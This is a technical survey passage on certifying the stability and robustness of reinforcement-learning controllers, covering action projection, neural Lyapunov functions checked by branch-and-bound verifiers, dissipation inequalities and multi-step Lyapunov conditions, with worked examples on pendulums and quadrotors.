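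*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) projects a learned signal onto a fixed set of inputs that includes zero, instead of onto a state-dependent set. The projection therefore cannot make the signal larger. If the learned part has a finite gain and the effect of past inputs on the plant fades geometrically, the deviation of the state is bounded. This bound holds for both finite-energy and amplitude-bounded disturbances. However, the plant must be stable before the learned signal acts on it.

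#### Actions held between time steps

The proof assumes the action is updated continuously as the state changes. If a computer holds the action fixed between time steps, an admissible action can overshoot. With no disturbance and a time step of 0.05 seconds, the scalar plant diverges if the action is stronger than about −40x, even though the condition u ≤ −2x allows such actions. Donti and colleagues tried time steps from 0.005 to 0.05 seconds, chosen partly to approximate continuous time, but did not include the sampling error in the certificate.

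### What projection costs

Projection raised the planner's loss under ordinary conditions by a factor of 2.7 to 4.6 on every plant except the microgrid. It raised PPO's loss by at most 57 per cent. The planner's loss probably rose more because the planner uses the exact equations to choose its actions, and projection rules out many of those actions.

Computing time depends on the shape of the admissible set. On the quadrotor, where D = 0 and the projection is a single formula, training with PPO took 159 minutes instead of 131. On the cart, which needs the iterative solver, training took 690 minutes instead of 87. Running 50 test episodes of the H-infinity plant took 64 seconds, compared with 1 second for ordinary PPO, or about 0.3 seconds of computing for each 0.01-second time step. The laptop processed all 50 episodes together, so a single projection may be faster, but these figures do not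 show that the method can run in real time.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, present a layer that needs less computation and handles ellipsoids, the shape that the H-infinity version produces. It uses a fixed sequence of polynomial steps instead of a general solver. Their learned drone policy and its safety layer fit on a small microcontroller, using about 36 KiB of program memory and less than 5 KiB of working memory. In simulated mazes, the policy with the safety layer never touched a wall, even before training, when every flight without the layer hit one.

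Projection can also slow learning. At x = 1 in the scalar example, the raw actions −1.2 and +5 both become −2. A small change in the weights then has no effect on the plant, so the gradient is zero and provides no direction for adjusting the network. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing* and compare two ways of training with projection. One computes gradients through the projection, while the other treats it as part of the plant.

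On four simulated tasks, they found that gradients through the projection caused several runs to fail when the policy was deterministic. Penalizing the distance between raw and corrected actions largely solved the problem. With this penalty, the method matched or outperformed the alternative but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For one class of algorithms with random policies, the two approaches produce identical updates. Donti and colleagues reduce the difficulty by adding the network's output to Kx, an action that is always admissible, so training can begin close to the admissible set.

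### Extensions to other plants and constraints

Urieli (2024), in *Non-Linear $H_\infty$ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, argues that the linear model used in the H-infinity version can forbid useful actions and may fail to stabilise a nonlinear plant. He extends the projection to plants with polynomial equations, but had not finished the experiments. A patent application, *Vehicle Control Systems Including Neural Network Control Policies with Non-Linear H-Infinity Robustness* (2026), describes the same approach for steering, braking and battery charging. Engineers may fit the polynomial to data, but the guarantee then holds for the fitted polynomial and applies to the vehicle only if someone also bounds the fitting error.

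Later work also tries to remove the restriction to a fixed Lyapunov function. In *LMI-Net*, Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026) build a layer that projects a network's output onto the solutions of a linear matrix inequality. They use it to design a controller and its certificate together for a family of disturbed linear plants. They show that the layer's iterations converge to a valid solution, but a fixed number of steps may not reach one, so an engineer who stops there should still check the inequality.

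*SOC-Net* (2026) applies second-order cone constraints to a simulated aircraft that must avoid an obstacle despite actuator errors. It replaces the Lyapunov function with a *control barrier function*, which keeps the state out of a forbidden region but does not require convergence. The worst actuator error grows with the size of the action, so the constraint has the same form as Donti and colleagues' condition with D ≠ 0. The evaluation runs each policy from 100 starting states under 102 scenarios: one without errors, 100 with random errors, and one with errors that push the aircraft towards the obstacle at every step.

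## A pendulum certificate checked by branch and bound

The quadratic functions and constraints in the certificates so far simplify the proofs but shrink the region that a proof can cover. Other work trains a neural network as the Lyapunov function, together with the policy. A verification program then checks the decrease condition over a whole region of states, using the actual sine and neurons.

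### Learning from counterexamples

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) set the pattern of alternating between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the policy and V by gradient descent until V is positive and decreasing at a set of sample states. The falsifier then searches the region for a state where either condition fails. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples and continues. If the falsifier proves that none exists, V is a certificate.

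Their falsifier was dReal, a general solver for logical formulas over real numbers, which becomes very slow as networks grow. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore used a fast gradient search to look for counterexamples during training. This search cannot prove that none exist, so a more powerful verifier checks the networks after training. Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang (2025) added a training region that grows as the policy learns to stabilise more starting states.

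These three papers certify stability without outside disturbances. A 2026 paper by Junnarkar and colleagues adds a persistent disturbance and an unknown part of the plant.

### How a program proves an inequality over a box

The verifier in the last three papers is α,β-CROWN. It proves statements of the form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). F can combine the plant's equations, the policy and V, as long as it can be computed as a chain of elementary operations.

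The verifier bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions on the current box. It combines these bounds into one linear function that never exceeds F on that box. The minimum of a linear function over a box lies at a corner and is easy to compute. If this minimum is positive, so is F on the whole box. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the test on each part, where the nonlinear operations are closer to linear. This procedure is called *branch and bound*. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

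The one-neuron loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x) shows how much the choice of bound matters. For positive x, V = x² decreases exactly where 2 tanh(x) − x > 0. Suppose we want to prove this inequality for all x from 0.1 to 1.9.

- *Using ranges only.* On this interval tanh(x) is at least 0.0997 and x is at most 1.9, so the expression is at least −1.70, which proves nothing. Shorter intervals do work, and seven are enough if one chooses the cuts well.
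- *Using a straight line.* For positive x, the graph of tanh lies above the chord between any two of its points. Replacing tanh with its chord gives a linear function that equals 0.099 at x = 0.1 and 0.012 at x = 1.9. Both values are positive, so one step proves the whole interval.

Neither method can include x = 0, because the expression is zero there. With ranges only, the outer end of each interval can be at most about twice as far from zero as the inner end, so the number of intervals grows without limit as the intervals approach zero. Papers that use such verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

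Splitting also takes more computation as dimensions are added. Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

### Invariance and dissipation

Junnarkar and colleagues work in discrete time. Let x be the state of the plant and the controller's memory together, and x⁺ the state one step later. Let d be the outside disturbance, w the output of the unknown part of the plant, and e the output whose size matters. Their theorem asks for a nonnegative storage function V with V(0) = 0 and a level ρ such that

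- *invariance:* V(x⁺) ≤ ρ
- *dissipation:* V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e)

whenever V(x) ≤ ρ, |d| ≤ d̄ and w satisfies its quadratic constraint. By induction, invariance keeps the state in the sublevel set, so the dissipation inequality applies at every step and adds up to the performance bound.

The invariance condition allows V to rise inside the set, as long as it does not exceed ρ. The corresponding matrix inequality is stricter. It requires

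V(x⁺) ≤ aV(x) + b|d|², with aρ + bd̄² ≤ ρ,

for constants a and b. This bound guarantees invariance, but it must also hold deep inside the set, where the next state is in no danger of leaving.

#### A quadratic constraint for the unknown part only

The verifier handles the motor's limit directly, as it does the sine and the neurons, so only w needs a quadratic constraint. In one experiment, w is an error in the motor torque u, with |w| ≤ 0.25|u|. Junnarkar and colleagues write w = 0.25cu, where c is any number between −1 and 1. These values of c give exactly the errors the constraint allows, so the verifier can treat c as one more dimension of the box.

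The error can vary over time and depend on the past, provided it stays within the limit at every step. This covers a motor whose strength fluctuates between 75 and 125 per cent of its nominal value, but not one that responds late. A delay needs an integral quadratic constraint, which gives the verifier no range for w at a single step. Junnarkar and colleagues leave the extension to such constraints for future work.

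Both conditions have the form "if A holds, then B holds". If a ≥ 0 expresses A and b ≥ 0 expresses B, it is enough to prove that max(−a, b) is positive. Ordinary neurons can compute this maximum, because max(p, q) = ½(p + q + |p − q|) and |p − q| is the sum of two ReLUs. The verifier can therefore treat the whole logical statement as part of the network.

### The training loop

The storage function is a quadratic function multiplied by a correction from a neural network ψ:

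V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + α tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))).

With α = 0.5, the correction factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. For any weights, V is therefore zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and its sublevel sets are bounded, so these properties don't need to be checked. Training adjusts P and ψ together with the policy, a recurrent network with two memory states and eight ReLU neurons. The policy and P start from a design that uses matrix inequalities.

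Each round of training begins with a box of states and estimates the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. The loss then has three parts:

- *Random samples.* The loss penalises violations of the two conditions at states, disturbances and model errors drawn at random from their boxes.
- *Counterexamples.* Random sampling can easily miss a thin region of violations. *Projected gradient descent*, which follows the slope of a function while staying inside a given set, searches for the worst violations. The algorithm stores them and trains on them again in later rounds.
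- *Anchors.* The algorithm picks 1,024 states around the edge of the first certified set, some inside and some outside. It penalises those that lie outside the current sublevel set, which pushes the set to grow.

When the search finds no violations for several rounds in a row, the algorithm tries to enlarge the box. It simulates trajectories from a wider region, keeps those that converge, and draws a new box around them. Training ends when the box stops growing.

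The loss contains no reward, so the training produces controllers that are easy to certify. The experiments don't show how much performance a reinforcement learning policy would lose under the same training. The algorithm can also keep a policy fixed and train only V, so it could certify a policy already trained for a reward.

### The final proof

After training, the algorithm freezes all the weights and uses bisection to search for the largest ρ that it can certify. For each candidate, it first runs the gradient search for a counterexample, because finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary. If the search finds none, α,β-CROWN tries to prove invariance and then dissipation. The candidate is certified only if both proofs succeed.

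The box has five dimensions in both experiments: the pendulum's angle and speed, the two memory states, and either the disturbance or the motor error. The pendulum has the same mass and length as Yin and colleagues' pendulum. Its motor can deliver up to 0.75 newton metres, only 2 per cent more than the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal, which is gravity's maximum.

In the first experiment, an outside torque of up to 0.075 newton metres acts on the pendulum, and the certificate must prove an L2 gain of at most 100 from this torque to the angle and speed. The second experiment has no outside torque but allows the 25 per cent motor error, and its supply rate is zero, so V must never rise. The table gives the certified areas in the angle-speed plane, in rad²/s, and the total computing times in minutes.

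| Method | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with motor error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Verifier, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Verifier, trained V | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Verifier, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

Most of the increase in certified area comes from the change of proof method. With the same controller and V, the verifier certifies 51 times the area in the first experiment and about 7.5 times the area in the second. Training both networks adds a further 52 and 35 per cent. The matrix method takes about two seconds, while the verifier takes between nine minutes and almost two hours on a fast graphics processor. Training took at most 19 minutes, so most of the time went into the proofs.

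The factor of 51 probably overstates the weakness of matrix inequalities, because the baseline keeps P fixed. It searches over the level ρ, the multipliers and the ranges of the local sectors for the sine and the motor limit, but takes P from a design step that assumed unlimited torque and no limit on the disturbance. Yin and colleagues' program chooses P to enlarge the certified region, and a baseline that did the same might certify considerably more.

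For the jointly trained networks in the first experiment, α,β-CROWN verifies a region with an area of 12.5, and the gradient search finds no counterexamples up to an area of 13.1. A better verifier could therefore enlarge the verified region by only about 5 per cent with this V. A larger gain would require a different V or controller.

The motor's strength helps explain why the second experiment certifies less. The worst disturbance leaves 0.675 newton metres of useful torque, which can hold the pendulum still at up to 67 degrees from upright. The worst motor error leaves 0.56 newton metres, which can hold it only up to 50 degrees.

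### What a gain of 100 guarantees

The dissipation inequality in the first experiment adds up to

Σ|x|² ≤ 100² Σd² + V(x₀),

where x₀ is the starting state and |x|² on the left counts only the pendulum's angle and speed. For a disturbance that stays at 0.075 forever, the same averaging as for exploration noise limits the long-run root-mean-square size of the angle and speed to 100 × 0.075 = 7.5. An angle of 7.5 radians is more than a full turn, so this bound says nothing useful about a pendulum that must stay upright.

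The inequality is just as weak at a single step, because under the full disturbance it allows V to rise wherever the combined size of the angle and speed is below 7.5. An ellipse with an area of 12.5 and a half-width of 1 radian would reach speeds of only about 4 radians per second, so V could rise everywhere inside it.

Keeping the gain at or below 100 is a weak requirement, as a simple controller shows. Suppose the motor acts like a spring with stiffness K, in newton metres per radian. Near the upright position, gravity acts like a spring with stiffness −0.736. A small constant push d then moves the resting angle by d/(K − 0.736), so the gain for slow pushes is at most 100 once K reaches 0.746. This is only 1.4 per cent more than the stiffness needed to keep the pendulum from falling.

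The main protection comes from the invariance condition, which guarantees that if the pendulum and the controller's memory start in the certified set, no sequence of pushes of up to 0.075 newton metres can drive them out of it, even if an adversary chooses the pushes. The L2 gain is also useful if the disturbance fades. If the disturbance has finite total energy, the angle and speed do too, and the pendulum returns to upright (apart from the gap near the equilibrium described below).

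For a persistent push, an engineer would also want to know how close to upright the pendulum stays. The largest invariant set doesn't show this, but the same verifier could search for the smallest one. If V also decreases everywhere between the two sets, every trajectory that starts in the larger set ends up in the smaller one.

### From the computation to a real pendulum

#### The controller's starting memory

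The certified set has four dimensions, but the reported areas cover only two, angle and speed. An angle and speed count as certified if at least one setting of the controller's memory puts the full state inside the set. If the memory always starts at zero, the certified region is a slice of the set, which can be smaller than the reported area. The controller observes both the angle and the speed, so an engineer could instead compute a suitable starting memory for each run.

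#### Time steps of 0.01 seconds

The proof applies to a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds by Euler's method, which holds the rates of change constant during each step. If the controller updates at exactly these steps, the model represents its timing exactly but still only approximates the pendulum's motion. Near the upright position, an uncontrolled deviation grows by a factor of 25.5 per second in the model and 26.9 in the exact equations, so the real pendulum falls slightly faster than the certified one.

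The disturbance allowance doesn't automatically cover this error, because the allowed disturbance changes the speed directly but not the angle. Euler's method leaves out the effect of acceleration on the angle within a step, which is about 0.001 radians when the motor's full torque acts alone. A proof for the real pendulum would need a second error term with its own limit.

#### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

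The verifier excludes points where the combined squared size of the state, disturbance and model error is below about 0.001, or a radius of about 0.03. This hardly threatens invariance, because even at full torque the speed changes by only about 0.2 radians per second in one step, so the pendulum can't leave a much larger set from there in one step.

The gap limits what the proof establishes about convergence. In the second experiment, the verifier proves that V strictly decreases outside the excluded neighbourhood. Since the certified set is bounded, V falls by at least some fixed amount at each step outside the neighbourhood, so the state must eventually reach it. This is stronger than the theorem's guarantee that V never rises, but it doesn't prove that the pendulum settles exactly upright. A separate analysis of the loop near the equilibrium could prove that.

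#### The box around the certified set

To speed up the proof, Junnarkar and colleagues draw a tight box around each candidate sublevel set. They find its sides by sampling states in the set and adding a small margin. Sampling can't prove that the box contains the whole set, and the verifier doesn't check any part of the set outside the box.

A rigorous alternative is to derive the box from the form of V. The correction factor is at least 0.5 in the first experiment, so V(x) ≤ ρ implies xᵀPx ≤ 2ρ. The i-th entry of the state is then at most √(2ρ(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) in absolute value. The resulting box certainly contains the set where V(x) ≤ ρ, but it may be larger, which would slow the proof.

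### Lyapunov functions from Lipschitz networks

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* includes the missing statement about persistent disturbances in its certificate. The disturbance can be as large as a known function ε(x) of the state. A constant ε describes an amplitude-bounded disturbance, while an ε that vanishes at the equilibrium describes a state-proportional one. A sum of the two can represent wind and model error together.

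The plant is x' = f(x, u) + Gd. For the worst allowed disturbance,

V' = ∇V·f(x, π(x)) + |Gᵀ∇V| ε(x),

which generalises Donti and colleagues' worst-case term to a nonlinear plant and a neural V. This expression must be negative everywhere in the certified set except within a distance μ of the equilibrium. The state then never leaves the set, and it ends up within a fixed distance of the equilibrium. Control theorists call this property *ultimate boundedness*.

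For example, take the scalar plant from the first section with k = 0.5 and |d| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1|x|. With V = x²,

V' ≤ −x² + 2|x|(0.1 + 0.1|x|) = −0.8x² + 0.2|x|,

which is negative whenever |x| > 0.25. Every trajectory therefore ends up within 0.25 of the equilibrium, or as close to that distance as one likes.

#### Why a Lipschitz limit speeds up the proof

The designer fixes the Lipschitz constants of the networks for V and the policy in advance. In principle this hardly restricts V, because a Lyapunov function multiplied by a positive constant is still a Lyapunov function. It does restrict the policy, since a controller whose output can't change steeply with the state may be too weak.

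The paper derives explicit limits on how fast the network's slope can change. For one type of network with Lipschitz constant 1 and two hidden layers of tanh neurons, the second derivative is at most 1.54 in any direction. If the verifier evaluates only V at the centre of a box, the Lipschitz constant allows V to differ from that value by up to 0.01 at points within 0.01 of the centre. If the verifier also computes the slope at the centre, the remaining error is at most ½ × 1.54 × 0.01², or about 0.00008. This tighter bound lets much larger boxes pass the test.

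Using slopes reduces the number of boxes more in higher dimensions. For n dimensions and a required accuracy δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows like (1/δ)ⁿ with the Lipschitz constant alone and like (1/δ)^(n/2) with slopes. For n = 4 and δ = 0.001, these are 10¹² and 10⁶, ignoring constants. The paper also uses third derivatives where the function is smooth enough.

The algorithm also reports success when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by at most δ, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. The inequality could then fail by up to δ. This is harmless for the decrease condition if the required rate of decrease exceeds δ everywhere outside the excluded ball, which an engineer can check.

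#### Results

On a pendulum whose motor could exert about 1.5 times gravity's largest torque, the method certified 72 to 75 per cent of the chosen box of states. The disturbance combined an oscillating torque with friction. The invariant region was 29 per cent of the box for Chang and colleagues' method and 23 per cent for a standard linear controller. Inside a radius of 0.3 around the upright position, the certificate allows V to rise.

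The proof works in continuous time, so it avoids the error of Euler's method. But like Donti and colleagues' proof, it assumes that the policy reacts continuously.

The paper also measured how long different verifiers need to prove the decrease condition when V has two layers:

| Plant | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | New verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16 minutes, or no result within an hour | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
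| Third-order system | 3 | 2 minutes, or no result within an hour | No result | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Over 4 hours | No result | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Over 6 hours | No result | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | Over 12 hours | No result | 9.5 hours |

Most of α,β-CROWN's missing results occurred because its calculations produced undefined numbers, not because it ran out of time. They are therefore weak evidence about its speed on Lyapunov conditions written in another form.

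Between four and eight states, each added state makes the new verifier take six to eight times as long. This is only a rough guide because the plants also differ in other ways. If the trend continued, a proof for a full twelve-state quadrotor would take years. Lowering the Lipschitz limit helps, but too little to offset this growth. Halving it for the robot arm's V reduced the time from 9.5 to 5.1 hours.

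### What current verifiers can solve

An annual competition gives a more independent view, because the organisers run all the tools on hardware of similar cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. In one benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, the task is to verify the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six states. The benchmark has 80 problems, with an average time limit of about half a minute each.

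Two simplifications make these problems easier to prove than a full certificate. Each problem covers only a random ring between two levels of V, so a proof for the whole region would need rings that cover all of it. A small ReLU network also replaces the quadrotor's equations, which removes the sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to this approximate quadrotor, and extending it to the real one would require a bound on the difference between them.

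A related benchmark, cersyve, tests whether neural certificates guarantee that controlled plants with two to six states stay inside a safe set. Six of its twelve problems have counterexamples and the other six are provable. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all twelve. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, computes bounds but never splits a box. It found all six counterexamples, so errors were easy to find on these problems, but it proved none of the six true statements because the proofs depended on splitting.

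Verifiers can now check Lyapunov and invariance conditions for small networks and systems with up to about six states in seconds or minutes, and for systems with eight states in hours. The same competition includes image classifiers with thousands of inputs, but those problems usually concern tiny changes to one image, whereas a Lyapunov proof has to cover a whole region of the state space.

The proof also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Anyone can check a matrix-inequality certificate by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix, but a branch-and-bound run may involve millions of boxes and usually outputs only the word "verified". In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such faulty answers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to produce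 proofs that a separate program can check.

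## Certifying a policy after ordinary reinforcement learning

Engineers train most reinforcement learning policies for reward alone, and the person who must approve a policy may not be able to retrain it. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, look for a certificate after training. They start from the *value function* J, which many algorithms learn along with the policy and which estimates the total future cost from each state (cost is reward with the sign reversed). If every deviation from the equilibrium has a positive cost, J is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, much like a Lyapunov function.

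### Why the value function can rise

The total cost is usually discounted:

J(x₀) = Σ γᵏ ℓ(x_k, u_k).

Here ℓ is the *stage cost* of one time step, and the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight. Splitting off the first term gives the Bellman equation, J(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γJ(x⁺), where x⁺ is the next state. Therefore

J(x⁺) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x, u)]/γ.

Without discounting, the total future cost J(x) falls at every step by the cost of that step. With a discount factor γ, it falls only if the current cost exceeds (1 − γ)J(x). Suppose γ = 0.8 and a trajectory has a cost of 0.1 in the first step, 1 in the second and 0 afterwards. J is 0.9 at the start and 1 after one step, so it rises even though the trajectory is about to reach its target.

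Discounting can also make the optimal policy unstable. Long and colleagues use the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u². The optimal policy multiplies the state by a constant F at each step. F is 0.42 for a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 0.72 for γ = 0.5, and 1.22 for γ = 0.25. Below γ = 1/3, future costs count so little that the policy lets the state grow, so no certificate can exist.

### The correction for linear plants

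For linear plants with quadratic costs, Long and colleagues build on a 2017 result by Romain Postoyan and colleagues, who add a quadratic term to the value function:

V(x) = J(x) + xᵀS₀x/ϖ.

A semidefinite program searches for positive definite matrices S₀ and S₁ and positive numbers ϖ and α such that

x⁺ᵀS₀x⁺ − xᵀS₀x ≤ ϖℓ(x, u) − xᵀS₁x for all x and u, and S₁ ≥ αP,

where xᵀPx is the value function without discounting. The added term may thus rise by at most the stage cost minus (α/ϖ)xᵀPx. Meanwhile J falls by at least the stage cost minus ((1 − γ)/γ)xᵀPx, because discounting can only lower the value function. In the sum, the stage costs cancel:

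V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −(α/ϖ − (1 − γ)/γ) xᵀPx.

V is therefore a Lyapunov function if γ > ϖ/(ϖ + α).

The added term matters most when the cost ignores part of the state. If the cost penalizes only position and motor force, it is zero at the moment a cart crosses its target at speed with the motor idle. J then rises by a factor of 1/γ, and the added term has to fall by more than J rises.

In the scalar example, the program succeeds only for γ above 0.8090, although the loop is stable for every γ above 1/3. The gap comes from rough estimates in the proof, not from the value function J, which is a multiple of x² here and therefore falls whenever |F| < 1, with no correction needed. For example, the proof replaces ℓ/γ with the smaller ℓ. Keeping the factor 1/γ would alone lower the bound to 0.764.

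### A decrease over several steps

The second idea is to stop asking for a decrease at every step. Let x₁, …, x_M be the next M states after x. V is a *generalised Lyapunov function* if it is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

(1/M) Σ σ_i(x) V(x_i) < V(x), with (1/M) Σ σ_i(x) ≥ 1,

at every state except the equilibrium. The weights σ_i are non-negative and may depend on x. The condition comes from Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard (2022), in *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, who use it to design controllers that plan several actions ahead. With M = 1 and a weight of 1 it is the ordinary Lyapunov condition.

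Suppose V takes the values 1, 1.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.25, 0.35 and so on, halving every two steps. With M = 2 and both weights equal to 1, the condition holds at the first value because the next two values average 0.95, which is less than 1. It also holds at 1.4, where the next two average 0.6, and at 0.5, where they average 0.475. V converges to zero even though it rises at every other step.

The general proof follows the same pattern. If the weighted average of the next M values is below V(x), at least one of those values must be. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of states, at most M steps apart, along which V decreases. Long and colleagues also assume that the closed loop is Lipschitz, which limits how far the state can stray between these points when it starts near the equilibrium.

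They also derive a multi-step version of the semidefinite program, and report that it lowers the bound on γ from 0.8090 to 0.6229 with two steps and close to 1/3 with more. The printed conditions cannot be right. In the scalar example with weights 0.2 and 1.8, the values S₀ = 0.01, S₁ = 0.9, S₂ = 100 and ϖ = 1 satisfy them and would certify every γ above 0.084, including γ = 0.25, where the state grows by 22 per cent per step. The matrix S₂ has a minus sign where, according to the proof, it should have a plus. With the sign corrected, the weights reported for 0.6229 give a bound no better than 0.97. The error does not affect the general theorem about multi-step decrease, which has a separate proof.

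### Leaving the set on the way to the equilibrium

In the numerical example, the trajectory starts on the edge of the sublevel set V ≤ 1, leaves it at the next step with V = 1.4, and returns one step later. The set is a valid part of the region of attraction, but it is not forward-invariant. If V is the square of an angle and the edge of the set is a mechanical stop, the joint hits the stop on its way to the equilibrium, so proving convergence does not prove safety.

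The weights limit how much V can grow. No single term of the average can exceed the whole, so V(x_i) < (M/σ_i)V(x) for every positive weight. Long and colleagues use the weights 0.4 and 1.6 in one of their pendulum experiments, so V may grow almost fivefold in one step. A weight of zero sets no such limit.

An engineer can deal with this in two ways. One is to also require the next M states to stay in a chosen box, as Long and colleagues do when they verify jointly trained policies. One of those states is back in the sublevel set, and the same argument applies from there, so the trajectory never leaves the box. Their box for the pendulum allows angles of up to 12 radians, almost two full turns, but an engineer could choose one that matches a real safety limit and repeat the proof.

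The other way is to build an ordinary Lyapunov function from V. For two steps and constant weights that average 1, let

W(x) = V(x) + ½σ₂V(x₁).

The change in W over one step is ½σ₁V(x₁) + ½σ₂V(x₂) − V(x), which the generalised condition makes negative. In the example, W takes the values 1.7, 1.65 and 0.85. Since V ≤ W, the set W ≤ 1 lies inside the set V ≤ 1, and it is forward-invariant. It excludes the starting point of the example, as it should. (Long and colleagues propose a similar sum with a small factor β in place of ½σ₂, but their proof drops a positive term. For β = 0.4, which they allow, the sum rises from 1.56 to 1.6 in the first step.)

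### Certificates for policies trained on reward

For a nonlinear plant, Long and colleagues keep the learned value function and train two further networks. One, φ, supplies the added term, and the other outputs the M weights. The candidate is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01|x|².

This form makes V zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere for any network weights, which is useful because a learned J is only an estimate. The last layer of the weighting network makes the σ_i average exactly 1. Training runs the fixed policy for M steps from random starting states and penalises every state at which the weighted average exceeds 0.98V(x).

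Using several steps helps in the pendulum task because the motor can exert only a fifth of gravity's largest torque, so the policy must swing the pendulum back and forth before it can reach the upright position. Each swing away from upright can raise V, but over 15 steps the weighted average falls. The second task is to swing up a pole on a cart, with M = 20. The policies come from the standard algorithms PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD-MPC, the last of which also plans with a learned model. The cart results omit PPO because its policy failed from some starting states.

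| Plant | Policy trained for | Steps M | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | Reward | 15 | No violation at 10,000 sampled states |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Reward | 20 | No violation at 1,000,000 sampled states |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | Certificate | 1 to 3 | Proof by α,β-CROWN |
| Vehicle on a circular path | Certificate | 1 to 3 | Proof by α,β-CROWN |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Certificate | 1 to 3 | Proof by α,β-CROWN |

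Only the last three rows contain certificates, and for those Long and colleagues trained the policy and V together. The evidence for the policies trained on reward comes from samples. Ten thousand samples without a violation suggest that violations occupy less than about 0.03 per cent of the region. But trajectories do not visit states uniformly, and most of them may pass through the same thin strip, which could contain the violations. A gradient search for counterexamples, which Long and colleagues use in the joint training, would be a harder test.

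Like most branch-and-bound proofs, the tests leave out a ball around the equilibrium, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart. Even if the condition held everywhere outside that ball, it would not guarantee a fast return to it. On the pendulum, each guaranteed 2 per cent decrease in V may take 15 steps, so V could take up to 525 steps to halve.

These policies are difficult to verify formally because the verifier would have to bound 15 or 20 consecutive copies of the plant and policy, and its bounds loosen with each copy. Long and colleagues say such problems are hard for current tools, especially when the weights depend on the state.

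In the verified experiments, going from one step to three enlarged the certified region by 109 per cent for the pendulum and by about 10 per cent for each of the other two plants. However, the larger region need not be forward-invariant, as the one-step region is. The verified pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the swing-up task, with a motor that can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

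### What a disturbance would require

None of Long and colleagues' theorems includes a disturbance, and Fürnsinn and colleagues state that they consider neither disturbances nor modelling errors. This omission matters more for a multi-step certificate than for an ordinary one. When V reaches 1.4 in the example, the state is outside the set where anyone has checked the condition. Its return depends on the exact equations, and a disturbance at that moment can move it to a state for which the certificate gives no guarantee.

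What one must add depends on the class of disturbance. For an *amplitude-bounded* disturbance, let x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) + d with |d| ≤ D, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the undisturbed closed loop. After i steps, the disturbed state differs from the undisturbed one by at most D(1 + L + … + Lⁱ⁻¹). If V has Lipschitz constant K, the weighted average rises by at most KDE, where E is the weighted average of those sums. The 2 per cent decrease outweighs this rise only where

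V(x) > KDE/0.02.

For L = 1.1 and equal weights, E is 1 for a one-step horizon and 13.3 for a 15-step horizon, so the region without a guaranteed decrease, measured by its level of V, becomes about 13 times as large. The Lipschitz constants must also hold everywhere the disturbed trajectory can go. A verifier could avoid Lipschitz estimates by treating each step's disturbance as another dimension of its box, but a pendulum with 15 steps would then need 17 dimensions.

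For a *finite-energy* disturbance, one can ask for a multi-step dissipation inequality with constant weights that average 1:

(1/M) Σ σ_iV(x_i) − V(x) ≤ g² Σ |d_i|² − |x|²,

where the second sum covers the disturbances during the same M steps. Each disturbance appears in M such inequalities. Adding them up from rest gives an L2 gain of at most g√M.

The literature on discounted value functions so far has explicit bounds only for *state-proportional* errors. In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) study a policy that is optimal for a model but acts on a plant that differs from the model by at most a multiple of |x| + |u|. They assume that the model is Lipschitz in the state and that the undiscounted value function is at most B times the state's part of the stage cost. These assumptions limit how much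 J can change between two nearby states. If the mismatch is small enough and γ is close enough to 1, J still falls at every step on the real plant.

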